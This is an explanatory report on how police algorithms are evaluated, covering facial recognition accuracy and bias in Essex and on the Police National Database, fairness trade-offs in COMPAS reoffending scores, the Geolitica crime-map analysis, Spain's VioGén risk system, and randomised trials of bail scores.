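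The footage and the volunteers' instructions probably explain more. The laboratory deliberately focused on faces that the system could process. Two cameras covered the whole width of the test area, and staff told volunteers to walk through it and not to look down at their phones. The software compared each face with a good photograph taken the same day, whereas a real watchlist contains custody photographs that may be years old.

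In Chelmsford, the actors walked past working police vans in winter, when there is less light and more people wear hats and scarves. Bland and Verrey examined whether covered faces contributed to the differences between groups. Both studies found that street conditions affect recognition, but the laboratory's best and worst days were only 9 points apart, so ordinary variation between summer days would account for less than a quarter of the gap.

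The software may also have changed. Corsight adjusted its algorithm after the Cambridge study, and Jennings does not make clear whether the laboratory tested it before or after the adjustment. Running one version of the software on both sets of recordings would best separate these causes, if the Chelmsford footage still exists.

Until someone does so, the laboratory's 89% best describes what the algorithm can achieve with good photographs and cooperative walkers. The Cambridge figure is the better guide to how many wanted people Essex's vans would have found in early 2025. The Southend replay gives some support to this view, because the live system found at most half of the apparent watchlist members, though eight people are too few to be conclusive.

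### Differences between groups

The laboratory found that the software recognised Black men in 94.3% of passes and white men in 86.5%, the highest and lowest rates among six groups defined by ethnicity and gender. Its test across all six groups gave a p-value of 0.15, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time. Bland and Verrey, however, found a statistically significant difference between Black and white people. If the watchlist had 100 people from each group, the software would recognise about ten more Black people than white people.

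These findings conflict less than they seem to, because both studies found a difference in the same direction and the laboratory's result is too uncertain to justify dismissing the Cambridge one. The laboratory's recognition rate was 3.2 points higher for Black than for white volunteers, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +7, so its data are compatible with either no difference or a fairly large one. A direct comparison of Black men with white men gives a p-value of about 0.002, or roughly 0.04 after a strict correction for the 15 possible pairs of groups.

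Better recognition can be a disadvantage. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports Bland's statement that a Black offender who passes the cameras is more likely than others to be identified. Two equally wanted people would then face different chances of arrest. The software also gives less protection to a missing person from a group it recognises less often.

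False alerts affect people the police are not looking for. At threshold 50, with 180,000 images, the laboratory found a false positive rate of 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. At threshold 40, the rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women. At threshold 55, only three people triggered false alerts (one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man), so the test had little chance of detecting a difference between groups.

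The laboratory acknowledges this but still classes the software as equitable at threshold 55. Its criteria count a difference between groups against the software only if the difference is statistically significant and has real consequences for the people affected. At threshold 50, the result depends on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 images, the expected false alert rate for Black women is 0.267%, above the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), so the software fails. With 1,800 images, the rate is 0.027% and it passes. The shorter list reduces everyone's risk, but a Black woman is still about five times as likely as the average person to trigger a false alert.

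Small numbers also limit what the other evidence can show. Four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Wilding and Booth report that Bland and Verrey thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation, yet Jennings summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications. In London, eight of the ten people (80%) wrongly flagged in a year were Black, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025). Judging whether that is disproportionate also requires knowing what share of the people who walked past were Black.

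Essex Police checked their past deployments and found no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. This check leaves out everyone the software missed. The force also does not normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot compare the ethnicity of the people it found with that of everyone on the lists.

### The pause, the audit and the restart

Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025. The first involved an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. The second came from a reasonable image and scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The third scored 75.46 and matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child, although the image file was more than twice the recommended minimum size.

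That last score matters because no false alert in the laboratory's test exceeded 61. A higher threshold would have prevented the second false alert, but one high enough to prevent the third would also have lost many correct matches. The force says on its website that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts. This explanation fits the first two better than the last two, as Jennings describes them.

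Essex Police paused deployments on 26 August. Jennings gives the false alerts as the reason, but also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. The force told reporters that it had paused because of potential bias, so both concerns may have contributed.

The Data Ethics Committee, which advises public bodies in Essex, discussed the two studies in November 2025. It advised the force not to ignore either result and suggested bringing the two research teams together to explain the difference (Data Ethics Committee minutes, 2025). The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its published account of the testing does not explain the difference.

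The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published an audit it had carried out in November. According to Biometric Update, the ICO rated data protection assurance as "reasonable" for the force's live facial recognition and "high" for its searches of recorded images. The ICO told the force to reduce the accuracy and bias risks before resuming. The ratings cover how well the force manages personal data and do not measure how many people the cameras recognise.

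By then the force had changed its settings. The system now ignores faces in the live video until they reach 60 pixels, up from 50, and rejects watchlist images in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. These changes should reduce false alerts but could also cause more misses, because the cameras have less time to capture a usable face. The force therefore needs a new seeding test to measure its current recognition rate.

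Deployments resumed in April 2026, still at threshold 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's figures for the first 22 deployments, in which the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts. Officers stopped people after 143 of those alerts and made 57 arrests, with no recorded false matches. Corsight says the force could not have made the same stops with its previous methods.

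An effect on crime is harder to show. Bland and Verrey found no noticeable impact during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch. A van parked in a town for a few hours would probably have only a small effect, which is easy to miss in crime statistics. The cameras can also help officers find wanted people without deterring anyone else.

### Predicted and recorded alerts

At the laboratory's rates, the restarted system should have produced about 62 false alerts from 353,000 faces (at 1 in 5,700) or about 6 (at 1 in 57,000). The lower figure is the relevant one because Essex uses short watchlists. Those for the 16 deployments on the force's website in June 2026 had between 1,872 and 2,645 images, about 2,200 on average. Scaling the lower rate to the average length gives about 8 false alerts.

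| Period | Faces scanned | Average watchlist | Predicted false alerts | Recorded false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | About 2,000 | About 50 | 4 |
| April to July 2026 | About 353,000 | About 2,200 | About 8 | 0 |

The website gives only 108,000 faces for the first period, which cannot be right because Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* had already reported 383,356 match attempts by early 2025. The larger total is also questionable, because it implies more than 55,000 faces per deployment from early 2025 until the pause, while the busiest of the 16 later deployments had about 33,000. The force may have run much busier deployments that summer or counted faces differently. Even if the true total were half as large, the prediction would be about 25 false alerts, not four.

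The shortfall may be partly because the prediction depends on the three volunteers who triggered false alerts. The mix of people walking past may also matter, since none of the laboratory's 168 white volunteers triggered a false alert at threshold 55 and Essex is a mostly white county. The laboratory's watchlist was also one third Black and one third Asian, which probably gave volunteers from those groups more lookalikes than they would have on a typical Essex list.

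The force may also have missed some false alerts. It counts an alert as false if the operator or an officer in the street decides that the person is not the one on the watchlist. After the restart, 30 of the 173 alerts did not lead to a stop, so no officer confirmed those identities face to face. If eight of those 30 alerts were false, the record would match the prediction. For one of the 16 deployments, the force also lists an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alert, and does not explain the discrepancy.

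The number of missed passes estimated from the same record depends heavily on which study is right. If all 173 alerts were correct, the software missed about 21 passes by watchlist members at a recognition rate of 89%, and about 168 at 50.7%.

This uncertainty also affects the choice of threshold. The force asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, to interpret the two studies. He advised keeping the threshold between 50 and 55, and going below 50 only when the need was exceptional. He said that lowering it to 51 would raise recognition by 1.7% but might not be worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

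The 0.23% applies to a list of 180,000 images, about 80 times as long as the force's lists. With 2,200 images and 353,000 faces, lowering the threshold would produce about ten extra false alerts and recognise about three more people. On the laboratory's figures, keeping the threshold at 55 was therefore reasonable, but Bland and Verrey concluded that the force could safely lower it. If the cameras miss half of the people sought, a lower threshold might find many more of them, so the force should test several thresholds with its own cameras and realistic watchlist photographs.

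### The Police National Database

Police also search for faces from recorded images, such as a still from a shop's camera. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and British forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A search can return several candidates, so its results depend on both the threshold and the maximum number of candidates the system may return.

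In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec algorithm used in the database. At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in more than 99% of searches for people who were in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false positive rates for people who were not in it.

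| Person in the search image | False positive rate | False results per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |

The rate for Black people was nearly 140 times that for white people, a difference that could not be inferred from the 99% figure. The Home Office says the imbalance arose at the operational setting "in a limited set of circumstances", but its summary gives neither the threshold nor the circumstances.

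After a database search, a trained operator compares the images, an investigator reviews any match, and police are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. These checks will catch some errors, but the algorithm selects the faces most like the one being searched for, which are the hardest for a person to reject. The association of police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than to design. Wilding and Booth later reported that retrospective face-matching software had confused a man with someone else, and that police had arrested him for a burglary in a city he had never visited.

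The Home Office commissioned the testing in winter 2023, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025) calls this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asks for "urgent clarity". The Home Office and police reissued training and guidance and asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue, with work expected to begin by the end of March 2026.

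The Home Office also bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory found settings at which the algorithm was highly accurate without significant differences between groups, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). That summary gives no error rates by group. Buyers and the public need those rates, and the number of false matches behind them, to tell whether the new algorithm is fair or the test was too small to detect a difference.

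## Scores that predict crime or reoffending

To check a reoffending score, evaluators score a group of people, follow them for a fixed period, often two years, and compare the scores with what happened.

The most disputed check of such a score concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched court and jail records for new offences. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method and results.

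### Ranking, calibration and error rates

Evaluators usually report ranking accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

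ProPublica used a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for when people reoffended. COMPAS ranked 66.4% of pairs correctly, and Northpointe, its developer, reported 68% in its own study. In that study, Northpointe described values of 0.70 or above as satisfactory and values between 0.60 and 0.70 as low to moderate, so both results were below the level it considered satisfactory.

The AUC depends only on how a tool ranks people by risk. If a programming error halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but a judge would read a 40% risk as 20%. A calibration check would catch this. It can also reveal that people with the same label reoffend at different rates depending on their group. In Broward County, 61.2% of men labelled high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who assumed the label meant the same risk for both would overestimate the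 women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

To work out error rates, ProPublica counted everyone labelled medium or high as flagged. It got these results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
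| Detection rate: share of reoffenders flagged | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 45% | 23% |

When ProPublica used the three risk labels, ranking accuracy was almost identical for the two groups, at 62.3% and 62.5%. An evaluator who reported only ranking accuracy would have missed the difference in errors between the groups.

If missing a reoffender is *r* times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, a court minimises total harm by flagging everyone whose risk of reoffending exceeds a threshold of 1/(1 + *r*). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of *r* from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold between 28% and 6%. In ProPublica's data, 31% of the people labelled low risk reoffended, so a threshold of 6% would flag almost everyone. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give more weight to the harm of wrongly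 flagging someone.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. Northpointe defended equal precision, also called predictive parity, as the standard of fairness and showed that flagged defendants in both groups had roughly the same chance of reoffending. Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica's analysis, but they defended calibration as the standard and found that COMPAS met it.

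Each measure answers a reasonable concern. A judge looking at a high score wants it to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants the same chance of avoiding a wrong flag as anyone else. Chouldechova proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both when the groups' base rates differ. For a base rate *b*:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

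If precision and detection are equal across groups, only the first factor can differ between them, and it rises with the base rate. Suppose a score has 70% precision and detects 70% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
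| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

People who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the score works equally well for both by Northpointe's measure. If the first group's false positive rate were lowered to 13% while precision stayed at 70%, the score would detect only 30% of that group's reoffenders. Giving both groups the same false positive and false negative rates would require precision of about 84% in the first group, so a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both. Precision and both error rates can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

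Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained even when only high scores counted as flags, the stricter cut-off that some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without using a threshold. They considered the average score of people who reoffend, *r*, and of people who do not, *n*. In a calibrated score, the average over the whole group must equal the base rate:

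*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *n* = *b*, so *n* / (1 − *r*) = *b* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose the average score in each group equals that group's reoffending rate. If the average score of reoffenders (*r*) and the average score of non-reoffenders (*n*) are also the same in both groups, the groups must have the same reoffending rate, unless the score predicts perfectly. For example, if reoffenders average 60% in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 40% in a group where half of people reoffend, but 17% in a group where 30% do.

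The theorems explain much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If precision (61%) and the detection rate (63%) had been the same in both groups, the recorded base rates would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of about 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points, and most of the remainder arose because COMPAS detected a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

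Unequal error rates can do harm even when they have a mathematical explanation. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged a longer penalty. If a flag added ten months, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants. For decisions about detention, ProPublica's measure therefore deserves at least as much weight as Northpointe's. If a flag brings help, such as treatment, the group with the lower detection rate is worse off. An evaluator should report precision, both error rates and the base rate for each group, so that whoever sets the policy can see whom its errors harm.

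### Records and missing outcomes

All these figures depend on accurate records. ProPublica matched scores to court files by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious fault in the two-year data. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it had followed for less than two years, but dropped people followed for equally short periods who had not reoffended. This inflated the base rates and precision. It did not affect the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

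Scores can also be miscalculated. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which disputes some of ProPublica's claims about the COMPAS formula, suggests that this may happen often with COMPAS. The swapped formulas in the Dutch probation tool OxRec were a similar error. An evaluator should recalculate a sample of scores from the original answers before testing whether the scores predict anything.

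A harder problem is that detention can hide the outcome a score is meant to predict. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold people before trial, and people in jail have little chance to reoffend in the community. Researchers can see what released people did but not what detained people would have done, which they call the selective labels problem. ProPublica excluded time in jail from part of its analysis. This avoids counting a jailed person as a successful release, but it does not show how that person would have behaved if released.

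Suppose 1,000 defendants have high scores. Judges release 600, of whom 300 reoffend, and detain 400. The reoffending rate among released people is 50%, but if everyone had been released, it could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. Researchers use several methods to try to narrow that range.

| Method | How it works | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Calculate the result as if none, then all, of the detained people would have reoffended | None about detained people, but the range may be too wide to be useful |
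| Matching or reweighting | Use released people to stand in for detained people with similar records | The records contain everything relevant that the judge knew |
| Comparing judges | Use people released by lenient judges to estimate what stricter judges' detainees would have done | Courts assign cases at random, and judges assess defendants in similar ways |
| Random release | Release some borderline defendants by lottery and follow them | The court can justify the risk, and the result applies only to similar defendants |

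Matching is the easiest method and often the least convincing, because the data may omit facts that influenced the judge. A judge may have detained someone because of a threat made in the courtroom, or released someone because a relative offered them a home. Comparing judges partly avoids this problem, but it provides no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

A fair test must also evaluate the score separately from the decisions based on it. Even if COMPAS ranks people accurately, judges may not make better decisions with it, and only a controlled trial can establish whether they do.

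### When arrests stand in for crimes

ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, following Northpointe's guidance. Police must detect an offence before they can make an arrest, so differences in policing can look like differences in behaviour.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A score trained on arrests will give the first group higher risks, and it will pass a calibration check against arrests. More arrest data would make the false difference look more certain.

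One remedy is to use outcomes that depend less on police patrols, such as violent crimes reported by victims. This assumes that victims in different groups report crimes at similar rates. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a US government report in which only 41% of violent-crime victims reported the crime to the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Violent crimes are also rarer, which makes them harder to predict. Only 20% of the people whom COMPAS flagged as at risk of committing violence in Broward County went on to commit a recorded violent offence.

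Researchers can also survey people anonymously about their own offending to estimate what share of offences leads to arrest. They have to assume that different groups answer equally honestly and that the people surveyed resemble those being scored. The surveys can correct a group's average, but cannot identify which individuals reoffended without being caught.

When no good second source exists, an evaluator can calculate how large the bias in arrests would have to be to change the conclusion. In ProPublica's data, the recorded reoffending rate was about 1.3 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. If police were about 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one, and no arrests were mistaken, the true rates would be equal. Local researchers can then investigate whether the bias was that large, since the calculation doesn't establish its actual size.

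### Feedback in crime maps

When software predicts where crime will happen, police patrols can affect the records it uses for its next predictions. For example, suppose two districts have equal crime, and each patrol records five offences a week wherever it goes. If a force happens to send six patrols north and four south, it will record 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will then send six north and four south again, and the records will never show that the districts have equal crime. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, patrols will record no more offences in the south.

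Dividing offences by patrols would correct this example, because both districts have five offences per patrol, but this method assumes that patrols are equally likely to find an offence in each place. A force could instead use only crimes reported by the public, which works if people in different districts are equally willing to call the police. It could also choose some patrol locations at random. Random patrols provide the best check on the software, but they send some officers to places where police expect less crime.

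Patrols can also deter crime, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. An evaluator testing a map's accuracy therefore needs predictions that police did not act on. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, found a large set of them in Plainfield, New Jersey. The city had bought predictions from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, but officials said police rarely if ever used them to direct patrols. The software had in effect run in shadow mode, making predictions on live data without influencing what police did.

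From 25 February to 18 December 2018, Geolitica produced 23,760 predictions, each for a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet square. Police visited 129 of the boxes at the relevant time, and The Markup excluded those. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a matching crime within the box during the shift. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet square to allow for inexact addresses, which favoured the software.

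| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without a patrol | 5,722 | Just over 10,000 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The success rates were low partly because the crimes were rare. If every robbery and assault had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been 2.4%, and the equivalent figure for burglary is about 1.1%. The actual rates were far below these ceilings. Across all the crime types it covered, Geolitica correctly predicted 34 of 336 reported crimes, or about 10%.

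Whether 10% is useful depends on how much of the city the boxes covered and how many crimes a simpler method would have predicted. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not compare it with a map of past crimes covering the same area. That would have been a harder test, because crime is often concentrated. One study cited by The Markup found that half of Seattle's reported crimes over 14 years happened on 4.5% of its blocks. In Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using Geolitica's software, the police chief wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

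The analysis covers one city in 2018, and Geolitica planned to close by the end of 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful for testing crime maps, which the EU AI Act does not list as high-risk. The analysis could not measure feedback, because there were too few patrols and Plainfield's crime reports did not record whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident.

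### VioGén, where a correct warning can prevent the outcome

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman attacked by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Women rated at high risk get more protection. If that protection prevents an attack, the rating looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a score rates 1,000 women as high risk, and 400 of them would be attacked without protection. Police protect them closely, which halves the number to 200. The score rates another 1,000 women as medium risk. Of these, 200 would be attacked without protection, and lighter measures reduce the number to 180. The recorded rates are 20% and 18%, so the score appears to barely distinguish the groups, although one would have faced twice as much danger without protection. If developers adjusted the formula to fit these outcomes, it would give too little weight to the warning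 signs that had led police to protect women successfully.

Closer supervision can also cause a validation to overstate the difference between risk levels. Police contact women assessed at higher risk levels more often, so they are more likely to learn of a new threat or a breached restraining order.

The system's current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). After an incident, an officer completes a form on the violence, the suspected attacker, the victim and her circumstances, checking the answers with other sources where possible. The software assigns a low, medium, high or extreme level. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, and each level carries compulsory protection measures. If nothing further happens, a second form updates the assessment within 72 hours at the extreme level, seven days at high, 30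 at medium, and 60 or 90 at low, depending on whether court measures are in force.

This version, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, and its new protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The protocol removed a fifth level, "no risk appreciated", partly because some women assigned to it later suffered serious attacks. Any validation of the old levels therefore needs to be repeated for the new ones, even if many of the questions are the same. The ministry says that the system does not use machine learning and that its cut-offs do not change as it operates.

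Published validations of the earlier forms examined ranking, detection, precision and other measures. The results were within the range reported for similar tools and supported using one form for the first assessment and another for regular updates. They are useful evidence that the answers on the forms contain information about danger. But the women in these studies had police protection, so the results describe how the scores and protection worked together and do not measure the risk each woman would have faced if police had done nothing.

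Researchers could separate the two by comparing women whose scores fell just above and just below a cut-off, since their original risks should be similar but their protection differs. The comparison should use the level the software calculated, before any increase by officers, and must assume that officers did not adjust their answers to reach a particular result. It would estimate the effect of extra protection near that cut-off, but not for women in the greatest danger. Researchers could also compare women at the same level whose local police had different resources, if the areas were otherwise similar.

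Officers' ability to raise VioGén's risk level is a safeguard only if they use it. *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that a New York Times investigation found police relied heavily on the software and rarely overrode it. A validation should therefore report results for both the software's level and the officer's final level. It should also count unanswered questions, because the ministry acknowledges that accuracy depends closely on the quality of the information entered.

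Police records of new attacks are another incomplete ground truth, because police may not hear of every attack. Martínez, García and colleagues asked whether foreign-born women suffered fewer repeat attacks or just returned to the police less often. They found that between 2015 and 2021, killings after an earlier report were five times as common among foreign-born women as among women born in Spain. Foreign-born women's low rate of repeat reports was therefore poor evidence that they were safer. As a remedy, the researchers point to VioGén's separate scale for the risk of lethal violence. Police are much less likely to miss killings than other attacks, but killings are so rare that they provide few cases for testing.

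### What the 2026 figures can show

*VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) gives the official distribution of active cases at the end of October 2026.

| Level | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 83.7% |
| Medium | 16,405 | 15.3% |
| High | 1,026 | 0.96% |
| Extreme | 20 | 0.02% |

Earlier that month, Madrid's regional government had asked for an urgent review of the system and its algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That share is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the risk levels are too low. Police reassess high-risk cases within a week and may soon move them to a lower level, while a low-risk case can stay active for as long as a court order is in force. High-risk cases therefore make up a smaller share of active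 cases on any one day than of first assessments. Checking whether the levels are too low would require the ministry to publish how many women at each level were attacked again and what protection they had.

The number of killings also cannot settle whether a risk score works. By 23 November 2026, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year. Of these women, 13 had previously reported violence and eight had restraining orders in force, according to Elia. The other 34 deaths may reflect failures to reach women in danger, but a score cannot classify a case that police do not know about. For the 13, investigators need to know whether the score was too low, the officer missed information, or the protection failed despite a correct warning.

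The rarity of killings also limits how precisely any score could predict one. In October, VioGén had 14,037 cases marked as having signs of very serious or potentially lethal violence. Even if these had included all 13 women, there would have been more than 1,000 marked cases for each killing. This does not make the other marks useless, because protection may have prevented some deaths and the mark also covers serious violence that is not fatal.

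Spanish officials disagree about how well VioGén works. Peralta (2026), in *La fiscala de Violencia sobre la Mujer rechaza que existan fallos*, reports that María Eugenia Prendes, the prosecutor for violence against women, rejected claims of failures in the system in July. But by December the interior ministry was preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings, according to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*. The next government will have to introduce the new protocol.

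Studying killings can reveal warning signs that the current form misses, but the ministry also needs to compare those killings with cases that did not end in one. If a factor appears in 60% of killings and 55% of all cases, it barely helps identify who is in danger. The ministry should test the revised form on later cases that were not used to choose the factors, because a formula fitted to a few dozen killings can match them by chance.

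## Field trials of whether a system changes decisions and outcomes

A revised VioGén form that predicts attacks more accurately helps a woman only if the police protect her differently because of it and that protection works. Similarly, bail scores and crime maps help only if judges or patrols act differently and their new actions change what defendants or potential offenders do. A field trial tests both conditions by comparing real decisions and outcomes with and without the system.

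### What to randomise and what to count

Comparing the months before and after a system is introduced is a weak test, because crime, staffing and court rules change too. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which cases, people, places or periods get the system. With enough of them, the groups with and without the system are otherwise alike on average, so the system is the likely cause of any difference too large to be due to chance.

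| Unit | Example | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin | The same judge decides both kinds of case | The judge learns from the score and applies the lesson to every case |
| Judge or officer | JudgeGPT in Pakistan | Each person works in one way throughout | Colleagues share the tool or its advice |
| District | Crime forecasts in Shreveport, Louisiana | Patrols can follow one plan | There are few districts, and crime may move between them |
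| Day | Crime forecasts in Los Angeles | The same officers work the same streets | Yesterday's patrols may still affect crime today |

Most of these risks are spillovers, or effects of the system on the comparison group. If a judge applies what they learn from the scores to cases without them, the two groups look more alike, which hides an effect. Burglars who move from a patrolled district to an unpatrolled one make the groups look more different, which exaggerates it. Randomising whole districts separates the groups better but leaves few units to compare, so a trial in six districts provides little more than six observations, however many crimes it counts.

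For a yes-or-no outcome, a common approximation gives the number of cases needed:

cases in each group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is the usual rate of the outcome and *δ* is the change the researchers want to detect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of finding a real change that large. If 28% of released defendants are arrested again, a trial needs about 3,600 cases in each group to detect a fall of 3 percentage points, and about 32,000 to detect a fall of 1 point.

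Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the results. Decisions are quick to count, but a changed decision is not necessarily a better one. The randomised trial of AI-drafted police reports measured writing time, which does not show whether the reports were accurate. Arrests are a poor outcome measure for a patrol trial because they partly reflect where officers spend their time.

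### The bail score in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County study as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Soon after an arrest there, a judicial officer (called the judge in the paper) sets the terms of the person's release before trial. These can be a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. People who can't pay the deposit stay in jail.

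The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's criminal history and age to rate their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two years.

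The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 early cases, about 40% of those enrolled. The figures below come from counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |
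| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges' decisions moved closer to the PSA's recommendations, becoming stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, so judges used cash bail about as often as before. They still went against the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked whether these decisions were more accurate. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person was then arrested for a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have been arrested for one without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, which is the selective labels problem again.

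Randomisation gets around the problem for a comparison of the two groups. On average, both contain the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. If judges with the score wrongly release fewer of these people, they must have set cash bail for correspondingly more of them. Any other change in the use of cash bail falls on people who would not have offended. The unknown share cancels out, which leaves:

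change in error rate = 2 × change in share wrongly released + change in share given cash bail

In Imai and colleagues' published counts, judges wrongly released 22.4% of all arrestees without the score and 21.3% with it. Cash bail rose from 25.2% to 25.6%. The error rate fell by about 1.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 9-point decrease to a 5.5-point increase. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant improvement.

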